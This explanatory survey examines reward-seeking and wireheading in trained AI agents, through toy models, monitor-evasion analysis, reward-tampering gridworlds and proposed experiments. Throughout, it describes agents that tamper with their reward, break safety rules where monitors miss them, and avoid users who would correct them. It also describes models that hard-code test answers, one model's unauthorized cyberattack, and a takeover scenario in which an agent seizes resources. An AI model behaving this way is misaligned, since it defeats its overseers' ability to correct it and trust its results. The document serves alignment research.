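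The difference matters a great deal after training. A terminal reward-seeker wants reward, which its developers can easily provide, but an instrumental one may want something they would never agree to. Reward stops being useful to the instrumental kind once it has a better way to get what it wants. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* describes this kind as far more concerning and says it is unclear how researchers could tell the two apart, even from a model's written reasoning.

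### A toy model of the competition

The earlier table of updates treated the advantage of grader reasoning as fixed. But a model also gets better at its tasks as it trains, and may improve fast enough that reasoning about the grader stops paying. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, analyzes this race with a small mathematical model. Its author starts by sorting every response into one of two kinds, depending on whether the model reasoned about how to get reward. The expected reward in one environment, meaning one type of training task, is

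p·s_r + (1 − p)·s_l

where p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, s_r is the success rate with it, and s_l is the success rate without it. The author calls s_l the local skill because it consists of habits that work in one environment and may not help in others.

Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid of one adjustable parameter. A sigmoid turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1 by the formula 1 / (1 + e^−x). Its slope at a value s is s(1 − s), so a quantity changes fastest near one half and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Taking the gradient of expected reward gives the pull that training exerts on each parameter:

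pull on p's parameter = p(1 − p)(s_r − s_l)

pull on s_r's parameter = p·s_r(1 − s_r)

pull on s_l's parameter = (1 − p)·s_l(1 − s_l)

The pull on p is the product from the earlier calculation, with the advantage now written as the difference between the success rates. In the other two formulas, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Suppose reward-seeking reasoning is rare at the start but works much better than the alternative.

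| Quantity | Starting value | Pull on its parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reward-seeking reasoning, p | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Success rate with it, s_r | 0.70 | 0.002 |
| Success rate without it, s_l | 0.30 | 0.208 |

The pull on the local skill is about 52 times the pull on p. The model practices the local skill in 99% of its responses, so that skill improves before reward-seeking reasoning can spread. If all three parameters learn at the same speed, p rises only from 1% to about 1.01% by the time the local skill catches up. After that, reward-seeking reasoning does worse than the alternative, and training reduces it. So a large advantage isn't enough for reward-seeking to spread in a single environment.

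Suppose the model trains on many environments at once, and reward-seeking reasoning is a single habit shared by all of them, while each environment needs its own local skill. Training on any environment then changes the parameter for p, but only training on the matching environment changes a local skill's parameter. With about 52 environments, p's parameter initially changes as fast as each local skill's.

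This is not yet enough for reward-seeking to win, because p starts at 1% and reward-seeking's advantage shrinks as the local skills improve. Reward-seeking wins if p reaches one half before the success rates meet, because it then gets more practice than the local skills and stays ahead. If the rates meet while p is still below one half, the local skills are getting more practice and pull ahead. Solving the equations numerically with these starting values gives a threshold of just under 70 environments.

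If reward-seeking reasoning initially appears in one response in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the threshold rises to about 700. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be before such reasoning takes over. *Physics of RL* calls this pattern a scaling law, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

Training can also favour reward-seeking without an initial advantage. If both success rates start at the same value, training initially has no tendency to change p. Reward-seeking can still become more common if its success rate improves faster for each response that uses it. But the model uses it in only 1% of responses, so its success rate would have to improve more than 99 times as fast per use as the local skill's just to pull ahead at the start. This could happen if thinking about the grader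 leads a model to try strategies it would otherwise never have tried.

The assumption about transfer matters most. If local skills carried over between environments as well as reward-seeking reasoning does, every environment would pull on both. The ratio of the pulls would stay at 52 however many environments there were, and training would favour the local skills. As a commenter on the post pointed out, some skills unrelated to graders, such as arithmetic, do transfer widely.

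The model makes several other simplifications:

- Every response either contains reward-seeking reasoning or doesn't, and a single number describes how likely it is.
- Both kinds of response can eventually reach a perfect score, so there are no tasks on which only a reward-seeker can succeed.
- Getting better at the task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about reward. The author considers this unrealistic, and expects that correcting it would make reward-seeking more likely.
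- Effects from different environments simply add up.
- All environments train in parallel, with no progression from easy to hard.
- Reasoning about reward costs nothing.

The last assumption favours reward-seeking when training penalizes length. It may also work against it, since one general skill could take less space to store than hundreds of local ones.

To relax the assumption that all environments are alike, the author placed up to 10,000 simulated environments at random points in a space, with more transfer between nearby ones and with varied starting skills. Reward-seeking again increased with the number of environments. But the simulation assumed that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers no worse than local skill, and these are the two most important things to find out about real models. The author proposes measuring them in small, purpose-built language models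 by giving the models a known advantage from grader reasoning and checking whether their training follows the equations.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, used reinforcement learning to train policies that could see a measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The policies then pursued the displayed payoff in kinds of task they had not been trained on, at the expense of the real task. This is some evidence that a habit of pursuing a payoff can spread across tasks, at least when the payoff is displayed. In most training runs the model has to infer what its grader will reward, and a habit of doing that may transfer less easily.

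Another toy model, in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, illustrates that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first, because a strategy that succeeds early is used more often and so gets more practice. Real training runs with similar starting points could therefore differ in whether they produce a reward-seeker. The evidence from real runs is mixed. Højmark and colleagues measured growing reward-seeking during the training of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such growth in the open model Olmo 3.

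### Penalties and imperfect monitors

A safety monitor that misses some violations is an imperfect grader, like the wrong tests and the reviewers with predictable tastes discussed above. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyzes agents that gain reward for completing a mission and lose reward if a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. He starts from an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although the model appeared to understand its safety instructions.

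Breaking the rule gives the agent more reward on average if the gain from doing so is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a successful mission is worth 1, the penalty is 2, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time if it follows the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, the average reward for breaking the rule is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 for following it. If the agent gets better at hiding and the monitor catches only 10%, the average reward for breaking the rule rises to 0.7. More training can therefore make the agent less safe, even if the rule and the penalty stay the same.

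Baum argues that reward optimization under these conditions can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what people want. He adds that separate alignment training may not help much, because an agent that can tell it apart from ordinary tasks can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) similarly compares the norms that training teaches to prices, since an agent will break a norm and accept the penalty whenever the gain is large enough. Training also treats a policy that always follows the rules the same as one that follows them only where someone would notice a violation. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* makes the same point about dishonesty, arguing that a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying.

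When training rewards policies equally, however, the outcome depends on pretraining and on how the network generalizes. The policy that breaks rules when nobody will notice gains an advantage only if it does so during training and earns more reward as a result. Even then, it need not be a reward-seeker. An agent could learn to break a rule whenever it sees no sign of a monitor, just as the CoinRun agents learned to run right, without ever forming an expectation about its reward.

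## Wireheading and agents that plan toward reward

Some agents use a model of how the world responds to their actions to predict the reward each possible plan would bring, then carry out the plan with the highest predicted total. The programmer builds in this pursuit of reward, so it does not have to arise from training. The long-standing worry about these agents is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal and neglects whatever the signal was supposed to encourage.

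### Rats with a bar to press

The original case of wireheading is a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and wired them so that pushing a bar sent current to the reward center. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the rats quickly became addicted, even forgetting to eat and sleep, and doctors have seen similar effects in patients with electrodes in their brains.

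The rats are weak evidence about planning, though. A rat that had never pushed the bar could not know what the bar did, and after the first push, ordinary reinforcement was enough to make another push more likely. Reinforcement would change the trash robot's lookup table in the same way if the robot bumped into its button.

A robot that plans can choose to press a reward button without first pressing it by accident. Suppose it has 100 steps left and gets a reward of 1 for each piece of trash it picks up. Each piece takes ten steps, so tidying would give a total of 10. A button five steps away gives a reward of 1 per press. If the robot plans with a model that includes the button, it will predict a total of 95 for walking over and pressing it for the remaining 95 steps, and it will go there at once. A robot using the lookup table would keep tidying if it had never pressed the button.

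Africa and Ting count wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. Usually in reward hacking, the reward function measures what it was built to measure, but this is a poor proxy for what the designer wanted. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement, so a better reward function doesn't help. They conclude that designers need agents that cannot control their reward signals. The theoretical work on planners offers another remedy, changing what the agent plans toward.

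### AIXI and the delusion box

The best-known idealized planner is AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes its setting, the agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and each action can depend on everything that has happened so far.

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its history, halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length. For each possible course of action, it takes the weighted average of the future rewards the programs predict, then takes the first action of the course with the highest average. No real computer could do this, but the definition lets researchers reason about what a perfect planner would do.

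*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demo of agents of this family, includes a grid with one tile that lets a visiting agent alter its own sensors so that every reward reads as about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by following the rules.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau generalized the wireheading problem by placing a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The agent can program the box to change anything that comes through. They asked which of four idealized agents would use it.

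| Agent | What it maximizes | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its input | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Feeds itself observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the environment | Avoids constant use, because faked inputs teach it nothing |

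For the reinforcement-learning agent, they calculated how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let P be that probability, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects without the box. In the worst case for the box, using it earns 1 if it exists and nothing if it doesn't, so its value is P. Not using it earns r̄ if the box exists, and at most 1 if it doesn't, for a total of at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

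P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work needs to be 67% sure before it uses the box, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. A higher expected reward from honest work, r̄, delays the use of the box, but if r̄ is below 1, the agent will still use it once it is confident enough.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat's wire, since in both cases an action directly raises the observed reward. But the problem does not require reward. The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal and still uses the box, because its goal is about its own observations rather than the world that causes them.

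Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that the environment can alter or destroy. Once such an agent has set its reward to the maximum, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. In the simplified case they analyzed, the reinforcement-learning agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

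Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt its reward. It can tamper with the reward function, such as by editing the program that computes the score or influencing the feedback that updates it. It can also tamper with the function's inputs, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a bug that made its GPS show that it had arrived. Everitt and colleagues count virtual reality as a human example of input tampering, since people build it partly to fool their own reward systems.

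The paper's running example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong and gives +1 per step for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. The agent can correct both values by walking over a tile where the user stands, and it can flip either value by stepping on another tile.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. Pushing in the rocks earns the agent 2 per step. After the user's correction, the most it can earn is 1. If it flips the diamond setting to +1 and pushes in everything, it earns 3, so a standard reward maximizer does that.

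The remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to judge future states by the reward function in force now. Write R(S; Θ) for the reward in state S under settings Θ. An agent planning at step 1 normally maximizes

R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

and the modified agent maximizes

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

Judged by the original settings, flipping the switch and pushing in everything is worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step, while pushing in only the rocks is worth 2, so the agent no longer has a reason to tamper.

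The agent may still resist being corrected. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of this agent, one that considers how a new reward function would change its later choices and one that doesn't. They also describe an alternative in which the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about an intended reward function that the agent cannot influence.

| Agent | What it does in the grid |
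|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Flips the setting and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function, and foresees that a new one would change its choices | Leaves the settings alone, but avoids the user |
| Uses the current function, and plans as if it would always apply | Leaves the settings alone, and neither avoids nor seeks the user |
| Treats feedback as evidence of what the user intends | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

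The guarantees depend on assumptions, for example that the reward function does not itself affect the world. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The agent that learns from feedback also needs a correct account of how feedback relates to what the user wants. It may also press the user for information in ways the user would hate.

An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function can still gain by tampering with its inputs, because the unchanged function gives a high score to a picture of a diamond taped over the camera. Hibbard proposes computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that taped up the picture would know there is no diamond behind it, so the picture would not raise its reward. This requires the reward function to read the agent's beliefs correctly, which nobody can yet do reliably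 for a large neural network.

Everitt and colleagues call any agent that optimizes a cumulative reward signal a reinforcement-learning agent. Their analysis therefore assumes such an agent. It does not address whether or how often training produces one, which is the question on which Turner disagrees with other researchers.

### The score and what the score stands for

A planner that learns about its reward from experience has to work out what causes it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that experience can never fully settle this. Suppose people type a high number into a computer whenever a robot has left the floor clean. The robot's reward could come from satisfying the people or from the number in the computer, and both hypotheses fit everything it has seen. If the robot takes over the keyboard and types the number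 itself, the reward arrives, so no observation will refute the second hypothesis.

The two hypotheses predict different results if the robot types the number, so a rational planner may find it worthwhile to test them. Suppose tidying earns 0.8 per step either way, while typing earns 1 per step if the number is what counts and 0 if satisfaction is. The robot gives the number hypothesis a 10% chance, and a test means typing for ten steps. With 1,000 steps left, tidying throughout has an expected reward of 800. Testing first and then doing whichever earns more has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 792, or about 813. With only 20 steps left, the expected reward is 16 for tidying and about 9 for testing, so a robot that plans only a short way ahead would not test.

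*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes an agent that values each plan by the worst prediction among the hypotheses it considers plausible. In the 1,000-step example, testing is worth 792 at worst and tidying 800, so the pessimistic agent tidies and leaves the keyboard alone.

The 2022 argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
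- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers prefer.
- Testing the hypotheses against each other is cheap.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

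The last two extend the argument from an agent that wants to control its reward to one that succeeds against human resistance. An agent that already receives the maximum reward can still make an interruption slightly less likely by acquiring more resources, much like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the conclusion as an agent outcompeting people for energy and leaving none for growing food.

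Cohen accepts that the third assumption can fail. A program that has only seen chessboards would probably attribute reward to winning at chess, since a theory about a computer's memory cells is much more complicated. He expects agents that work in the real world to be different.

The main objection is about motive. One critic granted that an advanced agent could think of the hypothesis about the number, but asked why it would care. A monk, for example, may believe that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still decline them because they would pull him away from the things he values.

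Cohen responds by imagining an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must treat reward as evidence of what counts as success and then pursue whatever causes reward, which he regards as deliberately optimizing reward. After learning this strategy, the agent would find it useful elsewhere. The agent's deeper reasons don't matter to him, just as we can predict that Edward Snowden would end up in jail if he tried to enter the White House, even if we don't know why he would try.

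The video games show that some tasks require an agent to learn from reward as it goes, but not that an agent asked to clean a floor will apply the same strategy to its own training signal. Che and Wu's policies, which pursued a displayed payoff in new kinds of task, are some evidence that it will. This is still an assumption about how a habit generalizes, though, and the formal argument doesn't establish it.

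### Gwern's objection about algorithms

AIXI by definition maximizes predicted reward, whereas a policy trained with REINFORCE need not predict reward. The machine learning writer Gwern Branwen has argued that Turner's essay therefore covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that readers have taken it to cover people and language models too.

Part of the objection concerns programs that search. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, uses a neural network to estimate who will win from a position and a tree search to look ahead through possible moves. Gwern points out that a long enough search reaches the ends of games and counts actual wins, which corrects the network's mistakes. When they are ahead, programs of this type give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because they are rewarded for winning regardless of the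 margin.

Turner's 2023 note had already limited the essay to model-free policy gradients. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead but thinks this has little practical importance, since he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit. He disagrees with Gwern about AlphaZero, arguing that if the network has learned to value captures, the whole system may pursue captures. He suggests that the answer depends on how much of the computation is search at run time, and says he would agree with Gwern if most of AlphaZero's strength came from searching on the reward itself.

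Suppose the network estimates a 70% chance of winning after a capture and 60% after a quiet move, but the true chances are 40% and 60%. A program that looks one move ahead and trusts the network will capture, while one that searches to the end of the game will play the quiet move. Real programs search to depths between these two, so Turner's proposal is reasonable. But it means that whether reward is the target is a matter of degree, and more computing power moves a program toward Gwern's description.

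Even a perfect search like AlphaZero's wouldn't wirehead. AlphaZero scores imagined positions by the rules of the game, and its model contains only the board, so none of its plans can involve the computer's memory. It is closer to Everitt and colleagues' remedy than to AIXI. Gwern is right that AlphaZero plans toward what its reward function rewards, but to tamper with its reward it would also need a model of the reward process and a reason to care about the signal.

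Gwern also objects that model-free training can produce a planner. For example, REINFORCE trained the recurrent network that learned to switch levers after a few failures, but Gwern regards what the network learned as equivalent to a model of the environment, with a running estimate of whether the levers have been swapped. If its input also included which lever currently gives reward, training would teach it to switch without failing first. Similarly, a person who hears that someone has moved the cheese can go straight to the new place, while a mouse has to find it by trial and error.

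Gwern accepts that the reverse also happens, since training can compress a planner's decisions into habits that need less computation. He says the outcome depends on the data, the environment and the amount of computing. But he has also said, without qualification, that reward is what people and language models optimize, and that this is why models such as Claude cheat. The lever network doesn't establish that. It uses past rewards to find the lever that yields reward, but no one has tested whether it would write false rewards into its own history if it could. Without that test, its goal could be either the reward or the right lever.

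### Language models that plan in writing

Reasoning models are a difficult case for Turner's scope note. They are trained with model-free algorithms such as GRPO, so they fall within the class the essay covers, but they can write several hundred words comparing options before they act. For example, a coding agent might notice that the tests only use short lists, compare a general sorting function with a table of stored answers, predict that the table is more likely to pass, and write the table. This agent is searching at run time for the option with the highest expected reward, and by Turner's own suggestion the algorithm's label should not matter much.

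Planning also weakens his point about exploration. He argued that AlphaStar would never stumble on a glitch that required 300 precise actions, but a model that can read the grader's source code might deduce such a glitch without trying anything. It can choose to exploit the glitch only if the idea occurs to it, because a language model compares a handful of options, while AIXI evaluates every possible course of action.

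The bigger difference from AIXI is that AIXI's criterion is fixed, while the coding agent's is learned. The agent could use the same reasoning to look for the program that would help the user most or the one that would pass the tests, and its aim may change from one prompt to the next. So Gwern's observation that language models can plan does not show what they plan toward. Training affects this through the pressures that Christiano described, and it favors planning to pass the tests wherever the tests are wrong.

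### Whether other goals would protect an agent

Turner also argues that an agent with ordinary goals would understand wireheading and refuse it. A robot that can predict the effect of pressing its button can also predict that its future self would care less about trash and put less of it away. He thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals and explains why people don't usually wirehead.

The risk grows with the size of the reward. If the two-action policy has a learning rate of 0.1, no baseline and a 1% chance of pressing, one press with a reward of 1 raises that chance to about 1.2%, and one with a reward of 10 raises it to about 6.8%. An agent that knew these numbers might accept an occasional small reward but would have good reason to avoid a large one.

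The argument also requires that the agent already has its other goals, cares about what happens after the next update, and expects pressing the button to cause an update. Pressing the button doesn't change a model with frozen parameters, so its other goals give it no reason to protect itself from the button, though they give it no reason to press it either.

An agent may also tamper to protect the goals it already has. Quintin Pope remarked to Turner that the AI would probably want control of the button, if only to stop anyone from using it to change its values. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking. That describes the motive fairly, but the developers would still lose control of the button. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent that foresees changes to its reward function behaves similarly. It leaves the settings alone and avoids the user who would correct them.

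Byrnes's raspberry example limits the argument further. It concerned learning that resembles evolution, such as policy-gradient training with updates after each episode. In that kind of learning, an agent protects its goals by earning high reward. An agent that learns continuously while it acts, as people do, should instead avoid an addictive drug that would make it stop caring about raspberries. The argument is therefore good evidence against an agent coming to want reward for its own sake, but the same foresight can lead a language model in training to seek reward as a means of protecting its goals.

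### Why most people don't seek drugs

People are the only generally intelligent agents available for comparison, and they learn partly from reward. Most know that some drugs produce intense pleasure, and most never seek them out. Some do, and many who become addicted find it very hard to stop.

Turner's explanation, that people protect the values they already have, fits the monk and the many people who refuse even to try heroin. But people also fear prison, illness and death, and it is hard to separate those fears from a wish to protect their values. Drugs also impair people, whereas Ring and Orseau note that the reinforcement-learning agent in their delusion box can still reason and receive information about the world.

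A commenter who had studied dopamine as a neuroscientist argued that people do optimize reward but are bad at it. The commenter said that when people consider entering the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would supply any experiences they liked, the pain of picturing their abandoned families outweighs pleasures they can imagine only vaguely. A smarter agent, on this view, would weigh the pain and pleasure more accurately and enter the machine. Another commenter replied that many thoughtful people adopt life goals that no longer depend on the needs that first inspired them, so greater intelligence needn't lead to hedonism.

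Byrnes's account of the brain lies between these views. He describes human learning as model-based reinforcement learning that updates continually. People imagine plans and choose those that appeal to them, and past reward has shaped which ones appeal. They plan using learned values and do not have to forecast their own reward signal. Someone can believe that a drug would produce enormous reward and feel no pull toward it, because no past experience has made the idea attractive. After a few doses, the idea becomes attractive. On this account, wireheading is a danger for people mainly once they have started, as it was for Olds and Milner's rats.

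Christiano replied to Turner that human brains do much more than learn from reward. A more limited theory, in which reward learning is one influence among several, seems solid to him, but he thinks it cannot support Turner's inference because the other influences could be what keeps people from pursuing reward. Cohen makes a similar point about instincts. He notes that young people feel attracted to others before any experience could have rewarded it, and he suspects that evolution also gave people instincts that cancel the appeal of easy pleasures.

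Turner's side can answer that genes may work through reward, by building circuits that make some experiences rewarding. Byrnes thinks these circuits have an outsized influence on what people end up wanting, though not the only one. In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, he treats human social instincts as a sign that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless, and urges researchers to find out how those functions do so.

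Language models also get motives from pretraining, not just from reward, and in that respect they are more like people than like AIXI. But pretraining can give them the idea of seeking reward along with the motives that might compete with it.

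## What each reading predicts when an agent can alter its reward

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often cheat on their tasks, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Gwern takes it as a sign that models optimize reward, while Turner thinks it shows only that they find solutions nobody intended. An experiment can help settle this only if the two readings predict different results, and for several obvious experiments they predict the same ones.

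### Two behaviors called reward hacking

Turner traces part of the confusion to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking covers two different behaviors. One is specification gaming, as when a model writes the tests' expected outputs into its program. The other is reward optimization, in which the model tries to raise the numerical signal for its own sake. It might overwrite the reward function to always return the largest number the computer can store, or leave the function alone and search for the text its reward model scores highest. In 2025, Turner wrote that experiments had tested only reward optimization by tampering, because nobody knew how to reliably determine why a model had chosen an action.

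Some cases are hard to classify. A model that was supposed to minimize a function's running time overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. A commenter on the 2025 post thought this looked more like reward optimization than specification gaming, and doubted that the distinction was natural. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of it. Everitt and colleagues would still call this tampering. But the case is weak evidence about the model's motive, since its task was to make a number small.

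*Confusion around the term reward hacking* divides the cases differently. Task gaming means cheating on a task that the prompt describes. Misspecified-reward exploitation means that training rewarded something the developers did not want and the model learned it, so diagnosing it requires looking at the training. A model that flatters people because its reward model favored flattery has exploited a misspecified reward without cheating at any stated task. A model that cheats at chess is gaming the task, but it may never have received a reward for cheating.

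### What each inference needs

Gwern infers that reward taught the model to cheat and that the model now cheats because it expects reward. Seeing a model cheat doesn't establish either claim. Azarbal and colleagues made a model cheat more by fine-tuning it on honest solutions, so a flawed reward is not the only possible cause. Reward can also teach a model to cheat without the model thinking about reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. They conclude that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other, although they expect models with sophisticated, general hacks to be reward-seekers more often.

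Turner's inference also has a gap. In an earlier reply, he accepted that a cheating model optimizes for passing the tests, but pointed out that it does not say it wants to pass them to raise the reward signal. But a model may act on a motive without stating it. More importantly, a model in an ordinary coding task usually has no way to reach the reward signal, so even if it wanted reward above everything else, hard-coding the answers would be its best option. Both readings therefore predict plenty of specification gaming and no overwriting of the signal in such tasks. To support Turner, a model would have to know that it could alter the signal and still leave it alone.

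Some commenters doubted that the difference matters much. One used "get reward" to mean doing whatever would score higher under an untampered reward function, and noted that a model with this aim behaves like one that wants the number itself, except where it can overwrite the number. Another answered that developers who expect a model to want the number should put more work into protecting the reward mechanism.

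### Five experimental designs

The table compares five experiments that give an agent some way to choose reward over its task, or that change what it thinks earns reward.

| Design | Selection reading | Pursuit reading |
|---|---|---|
| Paid tampering: the agent tries tampering during training and gets reward for it | Tampering becomes more common | Tampering becomes more common |
| New opportunity: training never pays for tampering, which becomes possible later | Tampering stays rare | Tampering is frequent once the agent notices the opportunity |
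| Forced choice: the agent can have the finished task or the reward, but not both | The agent finishes the task | The agent takes the reward |
| Changed belief: only the agent's belief about what the grader rewards changes | Behavior stays about the same | Behavior follows the belief |
| Costly tampering: tampering earns reward but damages the task that training taught | The agent declines | The agent tampers if this brings more reward in total |

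Africa and Ting prove that an agent maximizing its reward will always tamper if tampering earns the maximum at every step and honest work cannot. If tampering earns 1 and honest work at most 0.8, each step of work earns the agent at least 0.2 less. But an advantage of 0.2 also strengthens tampering in a policy that makes no predictions. In the earlier two-habit calculation, with the same learning rate, tampering would grow from 1% to half of responses in about 680 updates.

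Gwern describes a simulated agent that should push one block into a hole, where a camera ends the episode when it detects the block. The agent could push one block in front of the camera and then push several others into the hole. Gwern says even a lookup table could learn this trick, although it might take a long time. If tampering does not become more common, the agent most likely tried it only rarely, which is not evidence about its motives.

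The design becomes more informative if tampering yields less reward than the task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, adapted two existing puzzle games in this way for agents that start from random parameters. The agent has three needs, which can grow over time, and a spare action resets them to zero. The sum of the squared needs is called the drive, and the reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. The total reward is the starting drive minus the final one, so it can never exceed the starting drive of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, however often the agent resets its needs.

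Solving the puzzle gives a separate reward. On each of 200 sampled layouts per game, Metoyer found a solution that earned more than 0.75 in total, and the best solutions with the reset action used it once or twice. An agent that pursued reward competently would therefore press reset once or twice and solve the puzzle. If an agent keeps pressing reset and never solves the puzzle, the pursuit of reward does not explain its behavior, and the cause is a flaw in how it learned.

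When an agent can alter its reward for the first time, frequent tampering is evidence that it pursues reward, because no update has directly strengthened tampering. But the agent could also be extending a habit it learned in training. For example, a coding agent that learned to edit test files might edit a reward file because it looks similar. Researchers could check by adding a second file that also displays the score but that the agent knows has no effect on reward. A reward-seeker would edit only the file that affects reward, while an agent with a habit of editing scores would probably edit both.

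An agent that does not tamper with its reward may care about the task, but it may also have missed the opportunity or expected a penalty. One commenter on Turner's post thought a model would want to overwrite its reward only after encountering a chance to do so in training. If so, a model could care a great deal about scoring well and still ignore the reward file.

A **forced choice** applies Turner's test of the pizza without the pleasure to a trained model. In the fullest version of Redwood Research's proposed honest test, developers give an AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

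*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much smaller version, where the user asks for one kind of number but a hint in the prompt indicates that another kind will be rewarded. A model might follow any prominent hint, so the researchers also tried replacing the word "reward" with "cost" or "loss". Other versions of the prompt state that following the hint would be misaligned, or that humans will review any response that follows it.

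A model that does its task despite being offered reward to skip it may distrust the offer. Suppose a researcher offers a reward-seeker a reward of 1 for skipping its task, and the model thinks there is a 30% chance the offer is honest. Otherwise, it thinks, the offer is a test that gives a reward of 1 for doing the task and 0 for accepting. Accepting then has an expected reward of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for doing the task, so the reward-seeker does the task. It would accept only if it thought the offer was more likely honest than not. Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to believe them, but warns that both might fail.

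**Changed belief.** This design avoids the offer. Højmark and colleagues want to change only the model's belief about the grader, and they want the model to act on the new belief, not just recite it. They fine-tune the model on synthetic documents because it might disbelieve a claim stated in the prompt or suspect a test.

A model that wants to help its user could still change its behavior after learning what the grader likes. If it learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, it may infer that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and they control for it by giving the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%,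 the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that served its users would have a gap in the opposite direction. If reading about comprehensions made both copies use them more, subtracting one rate from the other would remove most of that effect.

A gap near zero could mean that the model does not care about graders, or that it did not recall the new belief. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* reports that models sometimes stated the grader's preferences correctly when asked but did not recall them during evaluations. A positive gap needs to be compared with the model's gap before reinforcement learning, since pretraining alone might make a model defer to graders. The choice between loops and comprehensions makes almost no difference to the user, so a model could follow the grader's preference there and still refuse to abandon a task to satisfy the grader.

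Turner's trash robot declines to press its reward button because it foresees that it would care less about trash afterwards. A comparable test could let a coding agent replace the grading script with one that passes everything, in a project where the user relies on the original script to catch errors. An agent that cares about the project should leave the script alone, because replacing it would let errors through.

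An agent might tamper with its reward without wanting reward. It might have overlooked the damage, or, as Pope remarked to Turner, it might want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Its next actions would help to distinguish these motives. A reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, while an agent guarding its values would have more reason to block further updates. Restraint would not prove that the agent doesn't want reward, since a reward-seeker would also leave the script alone if it expected a later grader to notice the damage and deduct more than the tampering had gained.

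### Reward as an end or as a means

None of the five designs distinguishes terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. Both kinds of model would choose the reward in a forced choice, and both would change their behavior if their beliefs about the grader changed.

*11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* proposes another test, in which researchers convince a model that no score will affect its long-term goals, for example by leading to changes in its parameters or its chances of deployment. A terminal reward-seeker should keep pleasing the grader, and an instrumental one should stop.

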